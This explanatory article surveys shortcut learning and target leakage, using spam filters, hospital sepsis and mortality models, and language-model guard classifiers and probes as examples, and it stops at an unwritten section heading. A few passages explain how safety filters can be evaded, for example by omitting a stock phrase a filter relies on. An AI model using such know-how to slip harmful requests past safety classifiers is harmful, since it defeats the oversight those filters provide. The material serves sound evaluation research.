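# Shortcut learning and target leakage in safety classifiers and evaluations

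## What shortcuts and target leakage are

Shortcut learning and target leakage can each let a machine-learning model score highly without learning what the score is supposed to measure. Both affect classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories such as harmful and harmless requests.

Suppose an email company builds a spam filter. Its staff collect 10,000 messages and label each one as spam or legitimate. All the spam comes from a single mail server, because the company gathered it during one attack, and none of the legitimate mail does. The engineers set aside 2,000 messages at random as a test set and train the filter on the other 8,000, the training set. The filter learns only to flag anything from that server, and it makes no mistakes on the test set. A week later the spammers move to another server and a bakery rents the old one, so the filter lets the spam through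 and blocks the bakery's email.

The engineers wrongly inferred that a program that sorts these 2,000 test messages correctly can recognise spam. Their arithmetic was correct, and the filter had never seen the messages before.

### Two definitions

The "target" in target leakage is whatever the model should predict. Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". In practice, information is legitimately available if the model would have it when someone needs its prediction.

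In an earlier paper, *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) define leakage formally in terms of time. A model uses data x at time t to predict an outcome y, which is settled only later, at t + Δt. There is no leakage if every value in x was already in place at time t and has not been updated since. Their simplest example of a violation is a model that predicts sickness from the number of days a person has missed at work. The correlation is strong, but the absences follow the illness, so they are not yet available when someone wants to predict who will fall ill.

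Many safety classifiers do not forecast anything. A request to a chatbot is harmful or harmless when it arrives, and no later event settles the matter. The legitimacy test still applies, but it turns on the conditions of use instead of the clock. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) describes a model that learns from notes which human annotators wrote by hand. The notes raise its score during development, yet they will be missing in use, since the whole purpose of the model is to spare people the annotation. (That paper calls the problem "feature-to-target leakage" and keeps "target leakage" for something else. The vocabulary of the field is not settled.)

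*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. It calls the feature behind such a rule a shortcut feature, though other authors often call the feature itself the shortcut. In the paper's toy example, a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

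At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures shows that shape is the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is in the eye of the beholder. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines spurious correlations relative to a task. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the task, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. For example, a model meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds takes a shortcut if it relies on the water in the background. If its makers had wanted it to classify by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance would be the spurious one.

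*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a single formal definition of shortcuts. Some identify them by their failure when the data change, some by the absence of a causal link to the label, and some by their brittleness under deliberate attack. The change in the first criterion is usually called distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. This criterion has the practical advantage that an evaluator can check it.

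### Four problems that are easy to confuse

A classifier that finds cows by looking for grass uses a shortcut, but its data do not leak, because the grass is in the photograph when the classifier makes its prediction and will still be in most photographs of cows next year. The rule might work indefinitely on a farm camera, but it fails on a cow at the beach, as Geirhos and colleagues report for real image classifiers. A leaked feature, by contrast, is missing or changed as soon as the model goes into service, so the score can collapse at once. A shortcut that stays available in use can keep the average score high for a long time while errors accumulate on unusual cases. This is a particular problem for safety filters, because people trying to get past them will look for those cases.

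Training and test examples can overlap even when no feature is suspicious. If the engineers accidentally leave copies of test messages in the training set, the filter can memorize their labels. The copies do not have to be exact. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) cites brain-imaging research in which image slices from the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets, which inflated the measured accuracy.

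Overfitting is the most familiar of the four problems. An overfitted model has learned quirks of individual training examples, so it does well on those examples but poorly on new ones. Ordinary test sets catch this. A filter that had only memorised its 8,000 training messages would do badly on the 2,000 test messages.

These distinctions are clean on paper, but real datasets often mix them.

In programs that predict the outcome of court cases, the same text can be both target leakage and a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examines decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, where the text of a case can contain phrases that disclose who won. These phrases are leakage because they come from the judgment, which doesn't exist yet when a claimant wants a forecast. They are also a shortcut because a model can use them to predict the outcome without using the facts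 of the dispute. Even people find them hard to identify, and the study's reviewers reached only 73% agreement when choosing between leakage and no leakage.

Overlap between training and test data can also lead to leakage. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) found that the port, berth and mooring date together almost identify the turnaround time. After a random split of the rows, 97% of test cases shared this combination with a training row, so a model could in effect look up the answer.

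Overlap between training and test data can also raise a model's score by rewarding overfitting. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) copied a random fifth of the test rows into the training data of three kinds of model on eight datasets. This raised AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by an average of 0.015. Random forests gained the most, 0.026, because they can fit very specific regions of the data and so were best able to memorise the copied rows. Logistic regression, which is more rigid, gained 0.007. The averages are small partly because several of the datasets were so easy that scores had little room to rise.

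Many authors use "leakage" to mean overlap and faulty data preparation as well as leaked features. Kapoor and Narayanan use this broad meaning in their survey, the best-known count of affected research. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), the count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

### How the answer gets into the data

A feature that gives away the answer has to enter the dataset somehow. Four routes account for most of the known cases.

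The plainest form of leakage is information recorded after the outcome. Rosset and colleagues describe a model at IBM that predicted which companies would buy a given product. The data on each company's dealings with IBM stopped at a fixed date, and the model predicted purchases in the period that followed. The team then added text from the companies' websites, but could obtain only the current versions. The names of IBM products such as Websphere appeared on the sites of companies that had already bought them. A model trained on this text would learn to treat the word "Websphere" as a sign of interest in buying Websphere. The team deleted the obvious product names by hand but acknowledged that subtler traces could remain.

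Labelling can also leave traces in the data that reveal the answer. In a 2008 competition won by Rosset and colleagues, the task was to find the hospital records of patients with pneumonia. To hide the answer, the organisers deleted the diagnosis codes for pneumonia and left the rest of each record unchanged. A patient whose only codes were for pneumonia now had a medical record with no diagnosis in it, and in the test data this guaranteed a positive case. The winners estimated that this trace alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, while the runner-up's entire entry scored 0.83. The winners' system reached its final 0.88 even without the trace as an explicit feature, apparently because its automatic processing of the records picked up the pattern anyway, so a team could have exploited the leak without knowing it existed.

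The source of the data can also stand in for the label. Another contest of the same year asked for signs of breast cancer in mammograms from 1,712 patients, and the patient identification numbers turned out to predict the disease:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

Rosset and colleagues suspected that the organisers had pooled data from several institutions, perhaps a treatment centre and a screening programme. The organisers later explained that they had combined different time periods to obtain more positive cases. On either account, the source of the data is a confounder, a property that varies with the label in the dataset, so a classifier may learn it instead of the label. Whether it is also leakage depends on how patients came to be in each group, which only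 the dataset's history can settle. If patients were in a group because they had cancer, Rosset and colleagues reason, the number gives away the outcome. If the groups were regions with different cancer rates, a model for use across those same regions could legitimately take the region into account.

Finally, the conditions of a test can reveal the answer. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. He was responding to subtle facial expressions of the people who asked them, and he failed when he could not see a human face. Geirhos and colleagues recount a similar anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. In both cases the experimenters had built the cue into the procedure. Safety tests for language models run the same risk whenever test prompts differ recognisably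 from ordinary users' requests.

### Why a random test split hides all four

Random splitting hides shortcuts and leakage because it makes the test set resemble the training set. If a cue agrees with the label in 99% of the collected examples, it will agree in about 99% of each set, so a rule that uses only the cue will score about 99% on both. This is true whether the cue is a late entry in a record, a trace of the labelling, a mark of the source or a quirk of the test procedure, because the examples already contain the cue before they are split.

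What matters is the expected loss E[L(Y, f(X))], where f(X) is the model's output for an input X, Y is the right answer, L is the penalty for a mismatch, and the average is over the cases the model will meet in use. A random split estimates the average over the cases in the collection. When the two populations differ, a larger test set makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct for the difference.

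For *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), the team inserted two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", into some of the film reviews in a training set. Whenever both words appeared, their order determined the label. The resulting classifier scored 100% on test reviews with the same insertions, while a similar model trained without them stayed at chance. Filippova and Ebert knew the score came from the cue because they had planted it, but a developer who came across the dataset later would think the classifier was excellent. Natural text contains such surface cues (shortcuts in wording, length or layout) without anyone planting them. For example, the phrase "7 out of 10" can be enough for a classifier to label a film review positive, even after someone has rewritten the rest to be hostile.

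Cross-validation does not help by itself. In the usual k-fold form, an evaluator divides the data into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until each part has served once as the test set. Averaging the k scores makes the result depend less on one lucky split. But Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that a stable estimate can still measure the wrong thing. Their example is a set of 600 short brain recordings from 30 people. If the model has to work on new people, the evaluator has 30 independent cases, not 600, and should keep all recordings from one person on the same side of the split. Applying the same rule to hospitals or datasets gives held-out-source evaluation, which tests the model on a source that contributed no training examples.

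Such grouping can expose a model that has learned to recognise sources, but it is much less effective against the other routes. For example, if every hospital adds the treatment to the record after the diagnosis, a model that uses the treatment to predict the diagnosis will also perform well at a new hospital.

### Scores, guard models and probes

Most classifiers give each example a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. For example, a spam filter might give three spam messages scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four legitimate ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches two of the three spam messages and flags one of the four legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 25%.

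AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The seven messages form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one spam and one legitimate message, and the filter ranks 11 of them correctly. In the remaining pair, the spam message scores 0.4 and the legitimate one 0.7, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. An AUROC of 0 would mean that the filter ranked every pair incorrectly.

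The mail-server filter gives each message a 1 if it comes from the bad server and a 0 otherwise. On its test set, all the spam scores 1 and all the legitimate mail scores 0, so the AUROC is 1. After the spammers leave that server, all the spam scores 0. If the bakery sends a quarter of the legitimate mail, that quarter scores 1. The filter then ranks the legitimate message above the spam in a quarter of the spam-legitimate pairs and ties the rest, which count half. The AUROC drops to 0.375, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

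Language-model safety relies largely on two kinds of classifier. One is the guard model, usually a language model itself, which judges whether a prompt to a language model or the model's response is harmful. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, one of 18 guard models that *TRACE* (2026) compares, was trained on 1.19 million prompts and responses with safety labels. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) notes that guard models like Meta's Llama Guard 3 work from the text alone, with no access to the internal state of the model they protect.

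A linear probe reads that internal state. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four models. Each layer of one, Llama-3.1-8B, computes 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A total above zero means "unsafe". Training finds weights that separate examples labelled safe from those labelled unsafe.

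Tsatsos tested whether probes, which classify prompts using a model's internals, detect more than surface wording. The test used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming vocabulary ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). On kinds of prompt absent from their training data, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so they did detect something beyond keywords. On prompts from an independent collection, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, with the text classifier at 0.64. At their default threshold, they flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded dangerous. The labels in that collection come from a moderation procedure and may contain errors, but Tsatsos still concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

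## Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a classifier to make its average error on the training examples as low as possible, regardless of what the features mean. If a mail server's address or a patient number lowers that error, the classifier gives it weight, because nothing in the data marks which features it was meant to use.

### When the cue is the better predictor

Suppose that half of a large set of requests are harmful, and that a filter can use two yes-or-no features. The intended feature matches the label in 90% of cases. A surface cue, such as a stock phrase, matches it in 95%. The two are independent given the label: among harmful requests, the cue fails no more often when the intended feature fails, and the same holds among harmless ones. The expected counts for 1,000 requests are:

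| | Intended feature right | Intended feature wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cue right | 855 | 95 |
| Cue wrong | 45 | 5 |

The best rule weights each feature by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This is ln 19 = 2.94 for the cue and ln 9 = 2.20 for the intended feature. Because of the independence, the rule can add the weights when the features agree and subtract them when they disagree. The cue's weight is larger by 0.74, which fits the counts, since the cue is right in 95 of the 140 disagreements. So the best rule always follows the cue, and a filter that ignored the intended feature would make the same decisions.

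| Test data | Best rule for the training data | Intended feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random split (cue matches 95%) | 95% | 90% |
| Cue made random (matches 50%) | 50% | 90% |
| Cue reversed (matches 5%) | 5% | 90% |

Collecting more requests from the same source would only confirm this rule, but better evidence of the intended property could change it. If the filter had a second intended feature, also right in 90% of cases and also independent, the two features would have a combined weight of 4.39. They would outweigh the cue whenever they agreed, and the best rule would then score 98% on a random split and 82% with the cue reversed.

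Training can favour a shortcut when it predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes an experiment in which networks were trained to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape could predict at most 75% of them, and coloured the images so that colour matched the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another. An ordinary network scored 87.4% on the training data but 17.1% on test images where colour matched only 10% of the labels. A network given the same images in grey scored about 73% on both the training and test data.

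In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) worked out the error-minimising rule for a two-feature version of this task. The rule's decisions depend only on colour, and after the reversal they are wrong 90% of the time. When shape was the more reliable feature, matching the label 90% of the time compared with 75% to 80% for colour, the decisions followed shape, and colour affected only the rule's confidence.

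Text classifiers fail in the same way. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) took comments labelled with one of four emotions and added the word "honestly" to all of the excitement comments, none of the neutral ones, and some of those in the other two groups. BERT, a small language model trained on these comments, scored 91.4% on new comments with the same pattern and 20.3% when the researchers reversed it.

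### Simplicity and the fading gradient

In these examples, the cue predicts the label better than the intended feature does. Neural networks can also rely on a cue that predicts the label less well than the intended feature if the cue is simpler.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. They stacked images of handwritten digits on top of photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these combined images reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Replacing the photographs at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, although one of the networks could reach 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

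Shah and colleagues gave networks one simple feature that could predict 95% of the labels and several complex ones that each predicted 100%. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and scored 100% on test data, but networks trained with it ignored the complex ones and scored about 95%. None of the many training settings that Shah and colleagues tried fixed this, though they note that others might. The data were synthetic, and the complex features had deliberately awkward boundaries, so the result shows that simplicity bias can be this strong, but not that it usually is.

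Training favours shortcuts partly because of how gradient descent works. It changes a network's weights in small steps, and each example pulls on the weights more strongly the worse the network does on it. With the usual loss for classifiers, the strength of the pull is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. If an untrained network gives p = 0.5 for every example, each one pulls with a strength of 0.5.

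If the filter from the worked example learns the cue first, the best it can do with the cue alone is to give its answers a probability of 95%. The 950 requests that fit the cue then pull with a strength of 0.05 each. The total pull towards the intended feature falls by about four-fifths, and half of what remains comes from the 50 requests that contradict the cue.

Earlier work had named this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it formally. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j. In symbols, dz_j/d(s_i²) < 0, where s is a feature's strength in the data and z is the network's response to it. The paper proves that, in very wide networks that behave almost linearly, starvation occurs between two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. In a small demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units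 learned a curved boundary between two classes of points. When the researchers moved the classes slightly apart, a nearly straight boundary was enough to separate them, and the network used only one of its two inputs. Longer training and the usual ways of limiting overfitting did not change this.

### Why the exceptions do not correct the model

The 50 requests that contradict the cue still strongly influence training. The intended feature gives the right answer for 45 of them, so training on them could lead the filter to use it. But a large network can also fit them by memorising them one by one.

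In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that training favours whichever solution needs the least memorising. In the worked example, a filter that relies on the cue has 50 requests left to memorise, while one that relies on the intended feature has 100. They prove a version of this for a linear model in which the cue is much less noisy than the intended feature. Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that fit all the training data, and memorising each example makes the weights larger. The squared size of the weights need only grow with the number of exceptions if the model uses the cue, but must grow with the whole dataset if it uses the intended feature alone.

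Their experiments with photographs showed the same pattern. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group. Networks large enough to fit every training example misclassified more than 60% of theirs, even though training gave extra weight to rare groups. Average error fell as the networks grew, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have preferred the larger ones.

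Memorisation can keep a model relying on a cue even when the intended feature always predicts the label. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, simulated this with a cue that was right in 90% of cases and quicker to learn than the intended feature. When the model had only these two features, it relied on the cue at first, then shifted to the intended feature to fit the exceptions, and classified new examples correctly. When the researchers added random noise to each example, the model used the noise to memorise the exceptions and kept relying on the cue. Training accuracy was perfect in both cases, so it could not distinguish them. In real networks, *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorisation to a small set of neurons that strongly affect performance on the exceptions in the training set but hardly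 affect it on other examples.

The effect of size on language models is less clear. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares three Tülu 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, that learned to act as assistants from the same examples. All three picked up accidental patterns in those examples, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The largest model was still affected, but the smallest was affected most consistently, which is the opposite of what Sagawa and colleagues found for images.

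### Feature strength

Classifiers rely more on some cues than on others that are just as accurate. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned small language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 99% of the training reviews, a cue indicated the correct label. When the cue was capital letters for negative reviews and lower case for positive ones, the accuracy of Gemma 3 1B on reviews without the cue fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. When the cue was a "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" label at the start, accuracy was still 84.2%. Probes could easily detect the speaker label in the model's activations, so a model can represent a cue without basing many decisions on it.

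A cleaner comparison makes two features perfectly correlated in training, so that both predict every label and average error does not favour either. In 2026, researchers set up 1,326 such comparisons among 37 features of text, using the language model Qwen3-1.7B. In one, all the code in the training data was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. When the researchers then tested the classifier on English code and Spanish prose, it sorted them by language.

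They summarised the results by giving each feature a single number for its strength, like a chess player's rating. The classifier should follow the stronger of two features, by a margin that depends on the difference in strength. Strengths estimated from the other pairs correctly predicted which feature the classifier would follow in a new pair in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes.

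Language and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the facts) were among the weakest. In one contest between features, emotional language and lying went together in the training data. The classifier was then tested on a flat-toned passage in which every sentence was false, and it put the passage in the unemotional, truthful class with odds of about 270 to 1.

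Probes and fine-tuned models ranked the features differently, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Geometry explains most of a probe's preference for one feature over another. Suppose feature A shifts the model's average activations by a vector a, and feature B shifts them by b. In training the two features always occur together, so the classes differ by a + b, and a simple probe points in that direction. A test passage with A but not B is displaced from the midpoint between the classes in the direction a − b. Its probe score is proportional to (a − b)·(a + b) = |a|² − |b|², so the probe classifies the passage by whichever feature moves the activations further.

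Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and the size of the shift predicts its results less well. When the prompt named the weaker feature as the one to classify by, fine-tuned models usually moved towards it, while probes on the averaged activations barely moved. Making the weaker feature more obvious, for example by turning every sentence into an absurd lie, shifted fine-tuned models by an average of 3.7 on the log-odds scale and probes by 0.22. In a 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning gave more weight to the safety-related features, especially harmfulness.

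These figures are provisional. AI systems wrote and ran most of the experiments. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but they gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

### A test of the explanation

If shortcuts persist partly because the gradient fades once the cue fits most examples, they should weaken under a training objective that a model cannot satisfy using the cue alone. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. A standard, or discriminative, classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input, and can stop improving once a cue is enough to predict the label. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the whole input given each label, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. It still has to model the rest of the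 input after it has learned the cue.

They trained both kinds from scratch on five benchmarks and chose settings without using any knowledge of the cues. The harder test was the worst-performing group for most benchmarks and an unseen hospital for Camelyon17. Accuracies are in percent:

| Benchmark | Ordinary test, standard | Ordinary test, generative | Harder test, standard | Harder test, generative |
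|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better on all five harder tests. On CelebA, however, a standard classifier trained on rebalanced data reached 68.9%, nearly matching the generative classifier.

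The image comparisons also don't separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture, since the generative models were much larger and had a different design. Larger standard networks did no better on Waterbirds, but the cleanest evidence comes from the text benchmark, where Li and colleagues trained the same architecture in three ways. The standard objective gave 35.7% accuracy on the worst group, adding the task of modelling the text without regard to its label gave 35.4%, and the generative objective gave 61.4%. Learning more about the text was therefore not enough, and the model had to learn how the text depends on the label. They also found that the gradient from examples that fit the cue soon vanished in the standard model but persisted in the generative one. This persistence is expected, because a generative model can always make an example slightly more probable.

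The experiment supports the fading-gradient account, but it doesn't change the result of the worked example. A perfect generative classifier would apply Bayes' rule to the same counts, get the same weights of 2.94 and 2.20, and follow the cue. Li and colleagues found something similar in simulations. Their generative classifier almost ignored the cue when the intended feature was very consistent, but when they made that feature noisier, it did worse than the standard classifier on both ordinary and harder tests.

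### When a shortcut is a legitimate predictor

If the cue will keep matching 95% of the labels, a filter that ignores it loses five percentage points of accuracy and gains nothing. *Gradient Starvation* argues that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting when the dominant feature is the same in training and in use. *Invariant Risk Minimization* notes that many classifiers predict labels that people assigned by looking at the input. If people everywhere label in the same way, the relation between input and label is stable, and minimising average error has a good chance of working, given enough varied data.

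Relying on a correlation is reasonable when it holds wherever people will use the classifier and average accuracy is what matters to them. Either condition can fail without a random test split revealing it. On CelebA, the standard classifier was right 92.4% of the time overall but about half the time on its worst group.

Some cues are partial evidence of the intended property. For example, a sentence that shares many words with another is somewhat more likely to follow from it. Singh found that word overlap can help a model judge whether one sentence follows from another, but that a model relied on overlap too heavily when it nearly always matched the label in the training data. Llama 3.2 1B scored 95.8% on data where this match held and 81.1% on balanced data.

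If attackers reverse the cue in a share s of requests, the filter in the worked example has an accuracy of 0.95 − 0.90s when it follows the cue. Once s exceeds 5.6%, using the intended feature alone is more accurate. Even below that share, an attacker who knows the stock phrase can get a harmful request through by leaving the phrase out.

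## How outcomes leak into patient records

Hospital staff write a patient's record while they respond to the illness. They order a test because they suspect something, start a drug because the patient looks worse, and settle the official diagnoses after the patient has gone home. A model trained on finished records can therefore score well by using traces of what the staff already suspected or later learned. Ordinary hospital work produces the same kind of cues that researchers plant on purpose in experiments.

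### Codes assigned after discharge

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with abdominal pain, and doctors diagnose appendicitis. The patient goes into septic shock and, several days later, has a cardiac arrest and dies. Professional coders then review the signed notes and assign the stay a list of diagnostic codes for billing, including codes for the appendicitis and the cardiac arrest. If a researcher uses that list to predict the death, the model receives the cardiac arrest code as if the hospital had known about the arrest at admission.

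Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, use a case like this to explain the problem, then measure how well models can predict death from the codes alone. Their data were 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from one US hospital. About 2% of the admissions ended in death. Given only the codes, three standard kinds of model predicted these deaths with AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that also used much of the rest of the record. The test set came from later dates and excluded anyone who appeared in the training data, but the codes were assigned equally late in both sets, so the split did not remove the leakage.

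The codes with the highest odds ratios in the simplest model, a logistic regression, were these:

| Code | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural haemorrhage with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |

An odds ratio multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the risk. A patient with a 2% risk of dying has odds of 1 to 49. A palliative care code multiplies these by 98, raising the odds to 2 to 1 and the risk to about 67%. Brain death is a way of recording death, so it is hardly a predictor of it. Palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders, which ranked highest in the other two models, record that people already expected the patient to die.

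Other leaks are harder to recognise. A superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that staff record a scratched eye only when the patient is otherwise stable, so the code may indicate a low risk of death.

Some diagnoses are known on arrival, such as a broken leg or long-standing diabetes, so part of the score of 0.97 may be legitimate. Ramadan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the codes for those diagnoses alone, so the size of that part is unknown. They also reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 used diagnostic codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common with private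 hospital data, which outsiders are less able to check, but they have no evidence on this.

### Traces of a clinician's suspicion

Discharge codes are recorded too late for a model to use, but even a doctor's order, which enters the record within minutes, can reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict.

A patient's record can include treatment for a suspected infection before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For example, a nurse notices that a patient is feverish and confused. A doctor suspects an infection, orders a blood culture and a lactate test, and starts antibiotics. The patient's measurements meet the sepsis criteria some time later. If a model raises its score after the doctor orders antibiotics, it counts as predicting sepsis before its official onset, even though it gives the doctor no new information.

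The best-studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations.

Part of that gap comes from the label. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, while the validation used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but calls its definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, also attribute at least some of the drop to the stricter label. A billing definition could inflate the measured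 performance of a model like this one in two ways. First, patients get the code when staff have recognised and treated the condition, and the model's inputs included antibiotics, which are part of that treatment. Second, a code assigned after discharge does not show the hour sepsis began, so it cannot be used to tell an early warning from a late one.

Epic responded in 2021 that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives, as quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but a higher threshold would not change the AUROC of 0.63. Later validations were also closer to the Michigan figure than to Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, from 2026, reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

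The 2021 study counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) moved the cut-off earlier, to the point where staff first acted. It treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as signs that staff suspected sepsis. Its data covered 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model had produced a score every 20 minutes, and the evaluation used each patient's highest score before the cut-off.

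| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before staff ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | 6% |
| Before staff ordered any of the four | 0.47 | 5% |

At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 79% of the septic patients at some point in their stay, but only 20% before the first order.

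Leaked suspicion probably explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because the record contains less of everything early in a stay, which makes the task harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this with their own simple model, which used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders, and its score fell from 0.60 to 0.51. So 0.09 of the 0.15 lost by Epic's model could reflect earlier and thinner data, and the other 0.06 is consistent with dependence on clinicians' orders. This split is only approximate, because a cut-off at the first order also changes the mix of patients and the share with sepsis. As Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, the drop therefore cannot directly measure how much the clinicians' judgment contributed. Whatever the split, before staff acted the model could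 not predict which patients would develop sepsis.

Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations with other workflows had published better results, including antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner and 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. An alert might produce such results even if it never identifies sepsis before the doctor does, because it could speed up treatment that someone was already considering. These results are therefore compatible with the AUROC of 0.47.

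But the evidence behind the reply is mixed. The 44% figure matches a before-and-after study that Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider prone to bias. That study identified its sepsis patients through billing codes, and staff newly alert to sepsis may also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients without saving anyone. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the timing of antibiotics.

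### The revised sepsis model

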